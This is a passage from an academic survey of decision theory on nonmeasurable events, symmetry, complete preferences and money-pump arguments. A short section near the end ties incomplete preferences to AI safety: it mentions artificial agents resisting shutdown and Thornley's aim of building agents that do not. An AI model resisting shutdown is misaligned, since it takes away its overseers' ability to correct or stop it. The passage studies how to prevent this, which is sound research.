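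Goodsell and Nebel prove that no total ranking can satisfy invariance if it is also additive, transitive and nontrivial and satisfies minimality, which means that it never ranks ∅ as likelier than another set. In a total ranking that satisfies additivity and minimality, every set is at least as likely as each of its subsets. Otherwise some subset would be likelier than the whole set, and removing that subset from both would make ∅ likelier than the remainder, which violates minimality.

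By totality, B ≽ C or C ≽ B. Robinson's conditions stay the same if we swap B with C and A with D, so we can assume B ≽ C.

1. Rotate B and C together so that C becomes A∪B∪C. The rotated B cannot overlap the rotated C, so it lies inside D. Invariance therefore gives D ≽ A∪B∪C.
2. It follows that D ≽ B. Rotate these two so that B becomes B∪C∪D. The rotated D lies inside A, so A ≽ B∪C∪D.
3. We now have D ≽ A∪B∪C ≽ A ≽ B∪C∪D ≽ D. By transitivity, all these sets are equally likely. Removing D from both B∪C∪D and D shows that B∪C ∼ ∅, so B and C are each as likely as ∅.
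4. Rotating ∅ leaves it empty, so B∪C∪D and A∪B∪C are also as likely as ∅. By additivity, so is the whole sphere, which contradicts nontriviality.

A shorter argument shows why totality causes the conflict. Let h be a half-turn of the sphere. By totality, X ≽ hX or hX ≽ X. If X ≽ hX, invariance under h gives hX ≽ X, because applying h twice restores X. The same reasoning works if hX ≽ X, so X and hX are equally likely in either case. Every rotation of the sphere combines two half-turns around suitable axes, so by transitivity X is as likely as any rotated copy of X. In a total, transitive ranking, invariance therefore implies symmetry, which is inconsistent with additivity.

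The general principle behind this argument comes from *Linear extensions of orders invariant under abelian group actions* (Pruss 2013). It applies whenever we can build every motion from motions that return everything to its original place when repeated enough times. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries [corrected]* (Pruss 2020) extends the result to comparative probability.

The first step does not apply to an agent who does not rank X against hX. Invariance is therefore the best reason that rotations give for incomplete comparisons, since it conflicts with additivity only when the agent has to compare every pair, while symmetry conflicts with additivity even when she leaves gaps. If invariance is a rule of rationality, the agent who ranks by containment has gaps that she cannot fill without breaking a rule, so she fails Jeffrey's condition.

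### Whether invariance is enough for fairness

Invariance and totality are compatible on the spinner. Pruss proves that some total ranking of the sets on the rim is unaffected by rotation and places every set strictly above its proper subsets. A construction Pruss credits to West also makes such a ranking additive. But such rankings can be very lopsided.

In a lottery over all the whole numbers, negative and positive, a total, additive and regular likelihood ranking that stays the same when we shift all the numbers equally must always favour the lower numbers or always favour the upper ones. If the numbers below 0 are together at least as likely as the rest, then by invariance the numbers below minus one million are at least as likely as all the numbers from minus one million up, and the lower part is likelier wherever we divide the numbers. If the numbers below 0 are less likely than the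 rest, the upper part is always likelier. Pruss also constructs an invariant ranking in which each number is as likely as any other, but the numbers 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on are together likelier than all the negative numbers.

Nobody would call such a lottery fair, so Pruss concludes that invariance does not capture our idea of symmetry. Goodsell and Nebel agree. The appeal of symmetry was the thought that a fair emitter is as likely to hit a region as any rotation of that region. An agent who satisfies invariance but not symmetry denies this. Anyone who uses invariance to argue for gaps therefore needs a reason to accept it that is not also a reason to accept symmetry.

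They also argue that invariance conflicts with everyday judgments. Suppose we divide the sphere into a thousand equal segments and paint all but one of them red. The particle is likely to land on red, each segment is as likely as any other, and the red region is as likely as any rotation of it. Two further principles seem obvious: a likely set is likelier than one that is not, and a set and its complement are not both likely. Given additivity, transitivity and some mild assumptions about subsets and complements, these judgments and principles are inconsistent with invariance, even if the agent cannot compare every pair of sets.

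The proof first shows that B is not likely. If B were likely, its complement A∪C∪D would not be, so B would be likelier than A∪C∪D. A rotation that takes C to A∪B∪C moves B inside D and moves A∪C∪D to a set that contains B. Some part of D would therefore be likelier than B. Since A∪C∪D contains D, it would also be likelier than B, which is a contradiction.

Since the red region is likely and B is not, the red region is likelier than B. The red region is as likely as its own rotations, so it is also likelier than every rotation of B, including B∪C∪D. Hence the red region is likelier than C, and by the same reasoning likelier than A∪B∪C. Taking complements, D is likelier than the white segment. So B∪C∪D is likelier than the white segment, and so is B, by rotating back. But infinitely many rotated copies of B fit on the sphere without overlapping. A thousand of them would together be likelier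 than a thousand such segments, which make up the whole sphere, and nothing can be likelier than the whole sphere.

Goodsell and Nebel take this as a reason to reject invariance and keep totality. A defender of gaps can reply with an agent whose committee consists of every finitely additive probability that agrees with area, and who calls a set likely if every member assigns it at least 0.99. The red region is then likely and B is not, but she does not judge the red region likelier than B, because some members assign B probability 1. Her comparisons are transitive and additive by Thong's result about committees, and they are invariant because rotating any member produces another member.

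This agent rejects the principle that a likely set is likelier than any set that is not likely. She considers B neither likely nor unlikely, because her opinion of it ranges from 0 to 1. The principle sounds undeniable if "not likely" means "unlikely", and everyday talk about rain or painted segments gives little guidance about a set like B. Still, she has to say that the particle will probably land on red, that it is not true that it will probably land in B, and that red is not likelier than B. Anyone who thinks "likely" marks a threshold on a single scale will find this hard to accept.

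### Dorr's doubt about symmetry

Dorr questions whether rotated sets deserve equal treatment. Most people would give equal credence to a coin landing heads more often than tails and to it landing tails more often than heads. Swapping heads and tails turns one proposition into the other, but the two are also equally simple, and Dorr thinks this equal simplicity is closely connected with our judgment. In contrast, "The pointer will stop at a blessed point" is much simpler than its rotated counterpart, "the pointer will stop exactly 17 9/44 degrees clockwise from a blessed point". If simpler hypotheses deserve more credence in general, an agent may treat these two differently.

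The argument from simplicity needs some care, because a red arc is also easier to describe than an arc 17 degrees away from it, but the paint does not make the pointer more likely to stop on the red arc. Dorr can answer that the two arcs have known, equal chances, which override any difference in simplicity, while the blessed set has no precise chance that could override it. But the agent also knows that God's blessing has no effect on where the pointer stops, so it is doubtful how much weight simplicity should carry here.

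Dorr objects to removing the blessing and considering a featureless disc, because nothing would then distinguish one nonmeasurable set from its rotations, and so it is unclear how the agent could think about that set in particular. If she has no opinion about any such set, her opinions can be symmetric without being imprecise.

Symmetry also brings back the problem about learning. Suppose God reveals that the blessed points form a Vitali set. An agent could respect both symmetry and countable additivity by giving the set and each of its rotated copies the same interval, say from 0 to 0.2. But if the ordinary spinner's lamp lights on an arc of length 0.1, a value inside this interval, her lower credence that she has the ordinary spinner falls whatever she sees, as before. Dorr would give up countable additivity anyway, but on the sphere even finite additivity conflicts with symmetry, so there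 he rejects symmetry.

### How arbitrary a complete ranking must be

If an agent gives up symmetry, we can use Robinson's pieces to calculate how differently she must value some tickets that differ only by a rotation. Suppose she has a finitely additive probability for every set on the sphere. The probability of B∪C∪D exceeds that of B by the combined probability of C and D, and the probability of A∪B∪C exceeds that of C by the combined probability of A and B. These two differences add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. She therefore values some dollar ticket at least 50 cents above a rotated version of it. Decompositions with more pieces bring the difference as close to a dollar as we like.

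The agent has no evidence that the emitter favours any direction. If she rotated all her opinions at once, the resulting probability would be just as coherent and agree with area just as well. Dorr grants that it is hard to imagine a principled reason for preferring her present opinions to the rotated ones. Goodsell and Nebel call such failures of symmetry extremely surprising and strange, but they say the same of the paradoxes that lead to them.

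Pruss adds that it looks ad hoc to give up symmetry only where a theorem forces us to. Suppose an agent wants a conditional probability for every event given any nonempty event. She can make these probabilities respect all shifts for a dart thrown at a line segment, but not all shifts and rotations for a dart thrown at a square. Yet equal treatment seems just as appropriate for the square as for the segment. One could reply that our sense of fairness comes from regions with a length or an area, where symmetry and additivity never conflict, and that we have no reason to trust it elsewhere.

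Whether the agent's ranking is irrational or merely unexplained depends on which features of her opinions she must justify. Dorr argues that demanding a principled basis for every feature of an opinion leads to absurd scepticism. People often have sensible credences that they can't derive from first principles, and defenders of imprecise credence face the same demand when choosing an interval's endpoints.

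The comparison with ordinary opinions is imperfect. Someone who estimates the chance of rain usually has some evidence, even if it is hard to turn into a number. The agent with the emitter has no evidence for favouring a set over its rotation, and she could avoid doing so by adopting every probability function that agrees with area. But then she would learn nothing from Dorr's spinners. To learn from them, she has to exclude some of those functions, and nothing in the story determines which ones.

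An agent who wants to learn about nonmeasurable events will therefore find some arbitrariness hard to avoid, and it would be harsh to call it irrational. This supports permitting her a complete ranking but not requiring one, since she can also learn with two probability functions, which leave gaps in the ranking. If rationality required a complete ranking, every agent would have to settle every comparison, including those for which she has no reason either way. Neither the strangeness of the paradoxes nor the everyday use of "likely" shows that she must.

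## Whether any agent has reason to rank nonmeasurable gambles, 2020–2025

A requirement of complete preferences is easier to meet if it covers fewer gambles. It could cover only bets on measurable events and gambles where the states that pay more than any given amount form a measurable set. If the prizes are bounded, an agent can rank all these gambles by their average winnings. Her comparisons of measurable events are then total, additive and symmetric, on both the sphere and the spinner. She no longer has to rank bets on Vitali's set or Robinson's pieces, or Pruss's gamble that improves with every extra turn.

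Savage considered this restriction without adopting it, but others have treated it as unavoidable. Goodsell and Nebel quote Bas van Fraassen, who wrote in 1989 that a requirement to have probability defined everywhere "would be unacceptable". Hoek's *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2020) criticises a 1991 passage in which van Fraassen draws this conclusion from Vitali's theorem. Vitali proved only that a probability defined for every subset of the circle cannot be both symmetric and countably additive. It takes a further argument to show that we should give up the requirement rather than symmetry or countable additivity.

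Some conflicts also remain when the domain is restricted to measurable events. The set R of successive one-radian rotations is measurable, yet regularity and symmetry conflict over it for an additive agent. The sets that Pruss compares in deriving the Banach–Tarski paradox from a regular ranking are also measurable. The restriction therefore helps an agent who treats events of length 0 as no likelier than the impossible event, but not one who insists on regularity.

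### Which idealisations make sense

Decision theory usually idealises agents as seeing every logical consequence of what they believe, so one might ask why they should not also consider every set of states. Liu answers with a condition called conceptual realism, under which a theorist may give an agent only abilities that the theorist, rather than some imaginary superior being, can conceive of. We know what it is to draw one consequence from a proposition, and can extend that idea to drawing them all. Liu thinks we have no comparable idea of considering nonmeasurable events when making a decision, and takes the Banach–Tarski paradox to show how little our geometric intuition helps with them.

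Liu would therefore let the events be the measurable sets, or just the Borel sets, which we can form from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Liu thinks we lose little by excluding other sets, because ordinary analysis and probability theory don't use them.

Conceivability and measurability do not coincide, however. Some sets of length 0 have as many points as the whole rim. Every subset of such a set also has length 0 and is therefore measurable, including subsets that nobody could describe. If the trouble with Vitali's set is that we cannot conceive of it, we should exclude these subsets too, which favours the Borel sets. We can also easily understand the story of Dorr's lamp without knowing which points God has blessed. We may be unable to conceive of a way to select the points, but an agent can bet on the lamp without selecting them.

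### Li's case for leaving events out

Li gives the name "credence totalism" to the view that rationality requires an agent facing a spinner, or any process with as many outcomes as a line has points, to have a credence in every set of outcomes. Li does not claim to prove the view false, but argues that its main motivation fails:

1. If nonmeasurable sets do not exist, every set of stopping points has a length, and totalism asks for nothing beyond ordinary probability.
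2. If they do exist, totalists need a reason for an agent to have credences in them, and the most prominent one is that these sets matter to what she can find out.
3. They do not matter in this way, because she cannot investigate hypotheses about them.
4. The mathematics of probability does not need them either.
5. She may therefore leave them out without being irrational.

For the third step, suppose the agent wants to test whether a lamp lights exactly when the pointer stops in Vitali's set. She would have to compare the lamp with the pointer's position. Even if she could measure this position with infinite precision, she could not tell whether the lamp should have lit, because the axiom of choice does not specify which member of each family belongs to the set. Real instruments only narrow the position to an interval, and she can use them only finitely many times.

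Leaving events out can be a mistake. In one of Li's examples, a lamp lights when the pointer stops in the first eighth of the rim, but the agent's events are all made up of whole quarters. Her best guess is that the lamp lights when the pointer stops in the first quarter, and she is wrong half the times she expects a light. Adding smaller arcs would improve her predictions, but Li argues that adding nonmeasurable sets would not, since nobody can derive predictions from them.

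The philosopher John Norton thinks it presumptuous to limit inductive reasoning to what human beings can construct. Li replies that a theory of learning from evidence may leave out hypotheses that no evidence can reach, which is different from assigning them probability 0. For instance, a machine learning algorithm searches for the best rule within some class of well-behaved rules, but its users can accept that the true rule might lie outside that class.

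The fourth step relies on Solovay's model, where most of classical analysis works without nonmeasurable sets. Li concludes that nonmeasurable sets come from one way of setting up the mathematics, not from what probability theory describes. Li borrows a comparison from Henri Poincaré, who warned geometers not to attach importance to features of a drawing that are due to the whiteness of the chalk.

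Li's own summary, *My First Academic Paper*, says this position would be challenged if ZF and dependent choice could not prove some theorem fundamental to probability. The best candidate it mentions is the Hahn–Banach theorem, the source of de Finetti's guarantee that coherent prices extend to all gambles. But an agent who bets only on measurable events can price her bets by length and does not need the guarantee. The theorem therefore counts against Li only if a theory of rational betting must cover every set of states, which is the point in dispute.

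### Whether science presupposes a chance for every event

Hoek defends totality for objective chances, the view that every event has a chance. Suppose a hidden random mechanism controls a lamp, and we press its button 100 times and see 81 blinks. We would normally conclude that its chance of blinking is about 80%, by comparing how well different chances predict the result. The 81 blinks count against a chance of 70% and very strongly against a chance of 10%. But the hypothesis that blinking has no chance value, not even zero, predicts nothing, so we cannot say whether the result counts for or against it. Hoek infers that our usual method rules this hypothesis out by presupposing totality. The method's success in science is then a reason to believe the presupposition.

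Hoek concludes from this that the continuum hypothesis is false, meaning that some infinite sets are larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. A spinner is certain to stop at some angle, but no single angle has a positive chance. If every set of angles has a chance and chances are countably additive, a theorem of Banach and Kuratowski implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. Later results imply, under the same assumptions, that there are very many sizes between the whole numbers and the line.

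To defend countable additivity, Hoek imagines a shaman who claims to draw the number 1 with chance 1/4, 2 with chance 1/8, 3 with chance 1/16, and so on. These chances add up to only 1/2, although he is certain to draw some number. A rival hypothesis doubles each chance, so that they add up to 1. Whatever number he draws was twice as likely under the rival hypothesis, so every draw counts against the shaman's claim. Hoek doubts that we understand a hypothesis about chance that every possible result would disconfirm.

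Li objects that a hypothesis without a chance does not fit the data as well as its rivals do, because no number measures its fit. Scientists also regularly use other standards, such as simplicity, to choose between theories that their data cannot distinguish. This reply doesn't show that the data refute the hypothesis, but it weakens Hoek's claim about what science presupposes. To study the lamp, we need to be entitled to assume only that its blinking has a chance, not that every set of angles has one.

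Hoek considers a similar reply, that perhaps only observable events have chances, and compares it to believing that observable emeralds are green while having no view about emeralds too small to see. As Hoek partly concedes, the comparison is imperfect, because nonmeasurable sets are known to behave strangely in other ways. Vitali's theorem also gives a specific reason to treat these sets differently, since they are the ones that create problems for symmetric chances.

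Hoek thinks we lose little by giving up symmetry, because no real spinner is perfectly balanced. But an uneven weight or a worn bearing explains only why the pointer favours some arcs over others. If we relabel the rim so that equally likely arcs have equal lengths, the spinner is fair for arcs again, and Vitali's argument applies to the relabelled rim. The imperfection does not explain why a nonmeasurable set on that rim should be likelier than its rotated copy.

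The conclusion about the continuum hypothesis also needs the axiom of choice. Li points out that in Solovay's model, every set of angles has a chance determined by its length, yet every uncountable set of real numbers can be paired one-to-one with the whole real line. Hoek is aware of this and replies that there are strong independent reasons to accept the axiom.

Even if Hoek is right, it does not follow that an agent must have complete preferences. She may be sure that the lamp has some chance of lighting without having any opinion about what that chance is. Lewis's principle determines what credence she should have only once she knows the chance or has credences about what it might be. A fact about the spinner would therefore not determine how she should rank the lamp bet against a sure 50 cents.

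### Events that a computer can recognise

Goodsell and Nebel call the refusal to compare nonmeasurable sets a hardline orthodoxy. This refusal conflicts with the principle that every set is at least as likely as its subsets. They also object that everyday propositions are not labelled as measurable or nonmeasurable. Forecasters assume that rain tomorrow is at least as likely as heavy rain tomorrow without first checking whether either proposition is measurable.

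Any event that a computer could recognise is measurable. Suppose we write the pointer's position as a decimal fraction of a full turn, and a program reads the digits one at a time and lights a lamp when it detects the event. When the lamp lights, the program has read only finitely many digits, for example 0.3141. Every position that begins with these digits would also light the lamp, and these positions fill an arc 1/10,000 of a turn long. The set of positions that light the lamp is therefore the union of a finite or infinite list of such arcs, which is measurable however complicated the program is.

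Some events take infinitely many digits to settle, such as the event that the digit 7 occurs infinitely often. We can still build this event from arcs. For each n, the set of positions with a 7 somewhere after the nth digit is a union of countably many arcs, and the event consists of the positions that belong to all of these sets.

Countable operations of this kind, applied to measurable sets, always produce measurable sets. Any measurable set lies between a smaller set and a larger one whose lengths are almost equal. Given a list of measurable sets, we halve the allowed error from each set to the next, as with the arcs that cover a countable set, so the total error for their union is as small as we like. Taking complements exchanges the inner and outer approximations. Every Borel set is therefore measurable, and we can show that a set is measurable by defining it using only these operations.

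### Events that someone can define

Mathematicians can define sets that no program recognises. One way is to project a Borel set in the plane onto one axis, keeping every value x for which some point (x, y) lies in the set. Nikolai Lusin proved that such projections are always measurable. But if we start with a Borel set in three dimensions, project it onto a plane, take everything outside the projection and project that onto a line, ZFC does not settle whether the result is measurable.

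The answer depends on further axioms. One of them, V = L, says that every set appears in a step-by-step construction defined by Kurt Gödel. It implies that some formula defines an ordering of the real numbers in which each number has only countably many before it.

Suppose two fair pointers spin independently, and a ticket pays a dollar if the first stopping point comes before the second in this order. If the agent learns only where the second pointer stopped, the ticket is worth nothing, because only countably many points come earlier. If she learns only where the first stopped, it is worth a dollar, because all but countably many points come later. So no price she sets before the spins can equal the average of her later prices in both cases. The set of winning pairs is nonmeasurable, even though a formula defines it.

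The definitions can look ordinary. *Any function I can actually write down is measurable, right?* proves that a polynomial of degree 7 with whole-number coefficients can be used to define 16 functions by taking greatest lower bounds and least upper bounds over real and whole numbers. ZFC does not settle whether these functions mark out the pieces of a Banach–Tarski decomposition of the sphere. They can if V = L. If there is a measurable cardinal, an infinite size far larger than Solovay's proof requires, the functions are all measurable and therefore cannot. Stronger assumptions of this kind make every reasonably definable set of real numbers measurable.

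This is a problem for a requirement that covers all measurable events, because an agent could write down a bet without being able to prove from the usual axioms whether she has to rank it. If the requirement covers only Borel events presented by a construction from intervals, she can tell from the construction that the requirement applies.

Li thinks definable nonmeasurable sets make no difference, because an agent can have a formula for a set without being able to detect its members. Such an agent might be able to say exactly what she had bet on but never find out whether she had won. For example, calculating the values of the 16 functions directly would require searching through all the real numbers.

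### Devices that settle the bet

In Dorr's story, the agent has no formula for the blessed points, but she does not need one because the lamp shows whether she has won. Li's point about testing still applies to what God tells her. A spinner with an ordinary winning arc could also produce any finite record of when the lamp was lit or dark, so she has to rely on God's word.

Pruss (2017), in *Supertasks and empirical verification of non-measurability*, imagines encountering a nonmeasurable event using a lamp whose switch survives infinitely many flips. Someone has access to the lamp at 10:30, 10:45, 10:52.5, and so on, approaching 11:00, and each time tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip the switch. Suppose that the tosses determine whether the lamp is on at 11:00, and that changing any one toss would reverse the outcome.

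Changing the first toss switches the lamp between on and off without affecting any probabilities, so if the event that the lamp is on has a probability, it must be 1/2. An even number of changes leaves the lamp as it was, and we can turn any opening run of tosses into any other with an even number of changes, by also changing the next toss if necessary. An opening run of any length therefore gives no information about whether the lamp is on. But under countable additivity, only events with probability 0 or 1 can be independent of every opening run, because a long enough run makes any other event that depends on the tosses either almost certain to occur or almost certain not to. Under countable additivity, then, the event that the lamp is on has no probability.

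The description of the switch does not guarantee that the tosses determine the outcome in this way. Pruss also notes that the example conflicts with causal finitism, the view, which he favours, that nothing can depend on infinitely many causes. If causal finitism is true, no agent will ever encounter this lamp.

An agent with limited abilities can still face the paradoxes. Suppose God connects the particle emitter to four lamps, one for each of Robinson's pieces, and tells her which piece goes with which lamp. She could rank all 16 events, from "none of the lamps lights" to "one of the four lights", by giving each lamp probability 1/4. But she contradicts this ranking if she also accepts that B must be as likely as B∪C∪D because one is a rotation of the other. Reaching this conflict requires God's information and a belief in symmetry, but not infinite memory. People and computers avoid the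 problem in practice because nobody gives them such information.

If someone does, leaving the events out is hard to defend, because the agent can see the lamps and may have bet money on them. A milder restriction avoids this problem by keeping every set as an event and limiting only the completeness requirement. The agent must rank all bets on measurable events, but she may rank others when she has a reason to. For example, she can prefer a sure dollar to the lamp bet and consider a set at least as likely as its subsets, which answers Goodsell and Nebel's objection about rain.

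This version secures a complete ranking of the bets that ordinary probability theory covers, and it is compatible with symmetry and additivity for those bets. But it drops the claim that a rational agent must rank all gambles. She can lack a preference both between the lamp bet and 50 cents and between the bet and 51 cents without breaking any rule. Someone who thinks she must rank these options has to show that not ranking them would harm her.

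## Exploitation and dominance as tests of complete preferences, 2022–2026

Gustafsson argues that gaps in an agent's preferences harm her, because a trader who knows no more than she does can use a series of trades, called a money pump, to get her to pay for something she could have kept for free. The argument does not depend on measure, symmetry or regularity. If it succeeds, the agent has a reason to rank the lamp bet against 50 cents even though she has no evidence about how to rank them.

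### A money pump for the lamp bet

Suppose the agent holds 50 cents and has no preference between the lamp bet and any sure sum from 40 to 60 cents. A trader offers her the bet for her 50 cents. Before the pointer spins, he will offer her 49 cents for the bet. She knows about both offers from the start. She doesn't prefer the 50 cents to the bet, so she may accept the first offer, and she doesn't prefer the bet to 49 cents, so she may accept the second. She then has 49 cents when she could have kept 50. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

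The lamp does not affect the loss, since she sells the bet before the spin. The nonmeasurable event matters only because it produces the gap. If she had been indifferent between the bet and 50 cents, she would have preferred the bet to 49 cents and refused the second offer.

The trader cannot count on his profit, because she might also keep the 50 cents, or take the bet and hold on to it. Gustafsson therefore calls this pump non-forcing and uses it only to derive a rule of caution. The derivation relies on these assumptions about choice over time:

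- It is irrational to make a series of choices that ends in paying for something one knew one could keep for free.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, and not on options she has already passed up. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
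- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she will in fact choose later.

By the first assumption, making both trades is irrational, so by the second, at least one of them is irrational. By separability, the later trade is not irrational, because the 50 cents are already gone and she does not prefer the bet to 49 cents. The earlier trade is therefore irrational, and by the last assumption it remains so even if she would have kept the bet. She should therefore not give up a sum for the bet if she will then have to choose between the bet and a slightly smaller sum.

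An agent who follows this rule escapes Chang's pump, but Gustafsson constructs another one against her. She again starts with 50 cents, and the trader makes up to four offers. Accepting one ends the trading, and if she refuses them all, she keeps her 50 cents.

| Offer | What she gets for her 50 cents |
|---|---|
| First | 49 cents |
| Second | 48 cents |
| Third | The lamp bet |
| Fourth | The lamp bet, less a fee of one cent |

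She uses backward induction, working out her choices from the last offer to the first. At the fourth offer she has no preference either way, so she might accept. Caution therefore requires her to accept the third offer, since refusing could leave her with the same bet minus a cent and could not lead to anything she prefers to the bet. The second offer is then in effect a choice between 48 cents and the bet, and she might take the 48 cents. So caution requires her to accept the first offer. This time her own principles require the choices that leave her with 49 cents. Gustafsson adds that if her preference gap also persists when the differences in money are larger, a longer series of offers can cost her much more.

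The argument requires her gap between the bet and the sure sum to remain when either is made slightly worse. Gustafsson has to assume this in general, but in the lamp case it follows from the usual model, which represents her opinion as a set of probability functions. If these give the lamp probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3, then after a cent is taken from either option, some functions still favor the bet and others the sure sum. Francis and Gustafsson concede that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

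Schwarz raises a different difficulty in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, which is that the trades a money pump requires may be impossible if the agent cares how she got her money. Outcomes have to include everything she cares about, so keeping 50 cents and winning back 50 cents would then be different outcomes. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent who cares only about money, and the lamp bet already involves such an agent.

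A harder problem is that Gustafsson's completeness axiom covers only prospects, which he defines as probability distributions over outcomes, and a bet on a nonmeasurable event is not one. Neither of the two pumps uses probabilities, so we can extend both to the lamp unchanged. But his arguments for the other axioms support expected utility only for lotteries with given probabilities. The only argument Schwarz sees for going further is that maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest general rule that gives the right results for such lotteries.

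Gustafsson also considers whether completeness is too demanding for a finite mind. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so the agent needs only a method for ranking them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. A calculator, however, accepts only finite strings of digits. A similar method could rank the countably many bets that someone can describe to the agent, but the rim has uncountably many sets of points to bet on.

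### An agent who remembers what she turned down

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that theorems prove that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. They infer that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility. Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's derive expected utility from axioms about preference and do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain bets guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's probabilities but not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

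Thornley proposes a rule that blocks money pumps. An agent who has turned down an option should not later choose anything she likes less than it. In Chang's pump, the agent who gave up 50 cents for the lamp bet must then refuse to trade the bet for 49 cents, though she still has no preference between the bet and either sum.

The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she uses backward induction. Suppose she passed up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B only if she prefers A to B, and choosing C instead would go against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she would then prefer A to C as well. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and so would have taken A.

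This agent violates separability, because what she passed up affects what she does now. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that even the more far-sighted agents in Gustafsson's book satisfy separability. Gustafsson defends the assumption by comparing the lost 50 cents to a sunk cost. Once she holds the bet, she can't get the 50 cents back, so it is unclear why losing them should count against taking 49 cents.

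The comparison is not entirely fair to the agent with the lamp bet. People usually object to honoring sunk costs because it leads someone to act against their present preferences, for instance by sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. She has no present preference to act against. She has to choose somehow, and she loses nothing by using her memory of the 50 cents to decide.

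Wlodek Rabinowicz would instead give up the assumption that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. For example, the function in the committee that gives the lamp probability 2/3 favours the first trade, and the one that gives it 1/3 favours the second. But no function favours making both trades, because every function ranks 50 cents above 49. Gustafsson answers that if no single choice is wrong, there is no moment at which the wrongness of the pair could guide the agent away from it. Thornley's rule does guide her when the trader offers 49 cents.

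How much this reply achieves depends on the question. Thornley wants to know whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, so it is enough for him that they could easily follow the rule. Gustafsson wants to know what rationality requires, so he can still ask why someone who forgets the rule and takes the 49 cents is making a mistake at that point. A defender of incomplete preferences might say that the person's mistake was losing track of the plan, and that there are ways to prevent this other than having more decisive preferences.

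### Comparing whole plans

Thornley's rule has a weakness in the series of four offers. With the rule, the agent no longer has to accept 49 cents. After refusing the lamp bet, she could not accept it with a fee, and after refusing 49 cents, she could not accept 48. Refusing the first offer therefore leads either to the bet or to 50 cents, and she considers neither worse than 49. But suppose she is sure she would take the bet at the third offer. She has no preference between the bet and 49 cents, so she may take the 49 cents immediately. The rule does not stop her, because she has not yet turned anything down, and she loses a cent she could have kept.

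In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) closes this loophole by having the agent compare whole plans. The plan of refusing everything yields 50 cents and beats the plan of accepting 49, so the agent rules out accepting 49 at the start. Later, she also rejects any plan that she earlier ranked below another plan available at the time. Petersen's rule builds on one that Bradley (2015) proposed for a single choice in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option that she considers exactly as good as a discarded one.

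Petersen proves that agents who follow the extended rule avoid both forced losses and losses that their preferences merely permit. The result holds whether they pick the best-looking plan at each step, reason backwards from the end, or commit to a plan at the start. Their preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as preferable" comparisons includes a strict preference. This condition holds exactly when some complete, transitive ranking preserves all of the agent's preferences. The ranking does not have to be additive or respect symmetry, so the rule can also protect an agent in the sphere case who could not fill the gaps in her preferences in the way Jeffrey requires.

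For choices made under uncertainty, however, Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and that her gaps come from her values. With the lamp, her gaps come from the lack of a precise probability instead. This difference doesn't affect the pumps above, because the trading ends before the lamp is tested and the bet can count as one more outcome, but it does matter if she learns something during the trading.

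Suppose she has a ticket that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and she regards the coin as independent of the lamp. She values the ticket at 50 cents. Someone then tells her whether the coin "matched" the lamp, meaning that it landed heads and the lamp lit or that it landed tails and the lamp stayed dark. If they matched, heads is now as likely as the lamp having lit, so her probability for heads spreads to the whole range from 1/3 to 2/3. The same happens if they did not match. Either way, she no longer prefers the ticket to a sure 40 cents, although she preferred it beforehand and knew this would happen.

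She can still avoid choosing a plan that is worse than another according to all her probability functions. At the start, she picks one of the functions and a plan that is best according to it. When she learns something, she updates that function, and the rest of the plan is still best according to the updated version, so she can keep following it. In the example, she keeps the ticket. This argument covers finite series of choices and evidence to which she gave positive probability.

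### Whether the gaps survive

An agent who follows one of her probability functions through a whole series of choices looks much like an agent with complete preferences. This raises the worry that a rule that prevents losses might gradually close the gaps in her preferences. Petersen calls a version of this worry the trammelling concern. It matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build artificial agents that do not resist being shut down.

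Petersen and Eric Chen answer with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to set off towards the water. We therefore cannot learn everything an agent's preferences permitted from what she does. Petersen also considers agents who do not foresee all their later choices. If no new options appear, such an agent never completes her preferences. If new options do appear, the number of options she cannot compare with one another limits how far she completes them.

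In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one critic objects that this redefines the problem. The critic argues that the agent still acts on a completed ranking, and that the rule only moves the completion to the first step.

The critic has a point about any single series of choices. If the lamp agent gives up 50 cents for the bet and then refuses 49, she acts like someone who values the bet at 50 cents or more. Her gap shows up only when we consider what else she might have done. She could just as well have kept the 50 cents and refused to exchange them for the bet plus a cent, which no agent who valued the bet at 50 cents or more would do. John Wentworth and David Lorell give the general reason in *Why Not Subagents?*, which is that no single utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between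 anchovy and either of them. They also argued that agents with such gaps choose dominated strategies, and Petersen's theorems answer that claim.

Gaps in preferences also force a choice between two principles that agree when preferences are complete. We can adapt an example from Francis and Gustafsson to the lamp by treating the lamp bet as an outcome.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | 50 cents | The lamp bet |
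| Second ticket | The lamp bet plus a cent | 51 cents |

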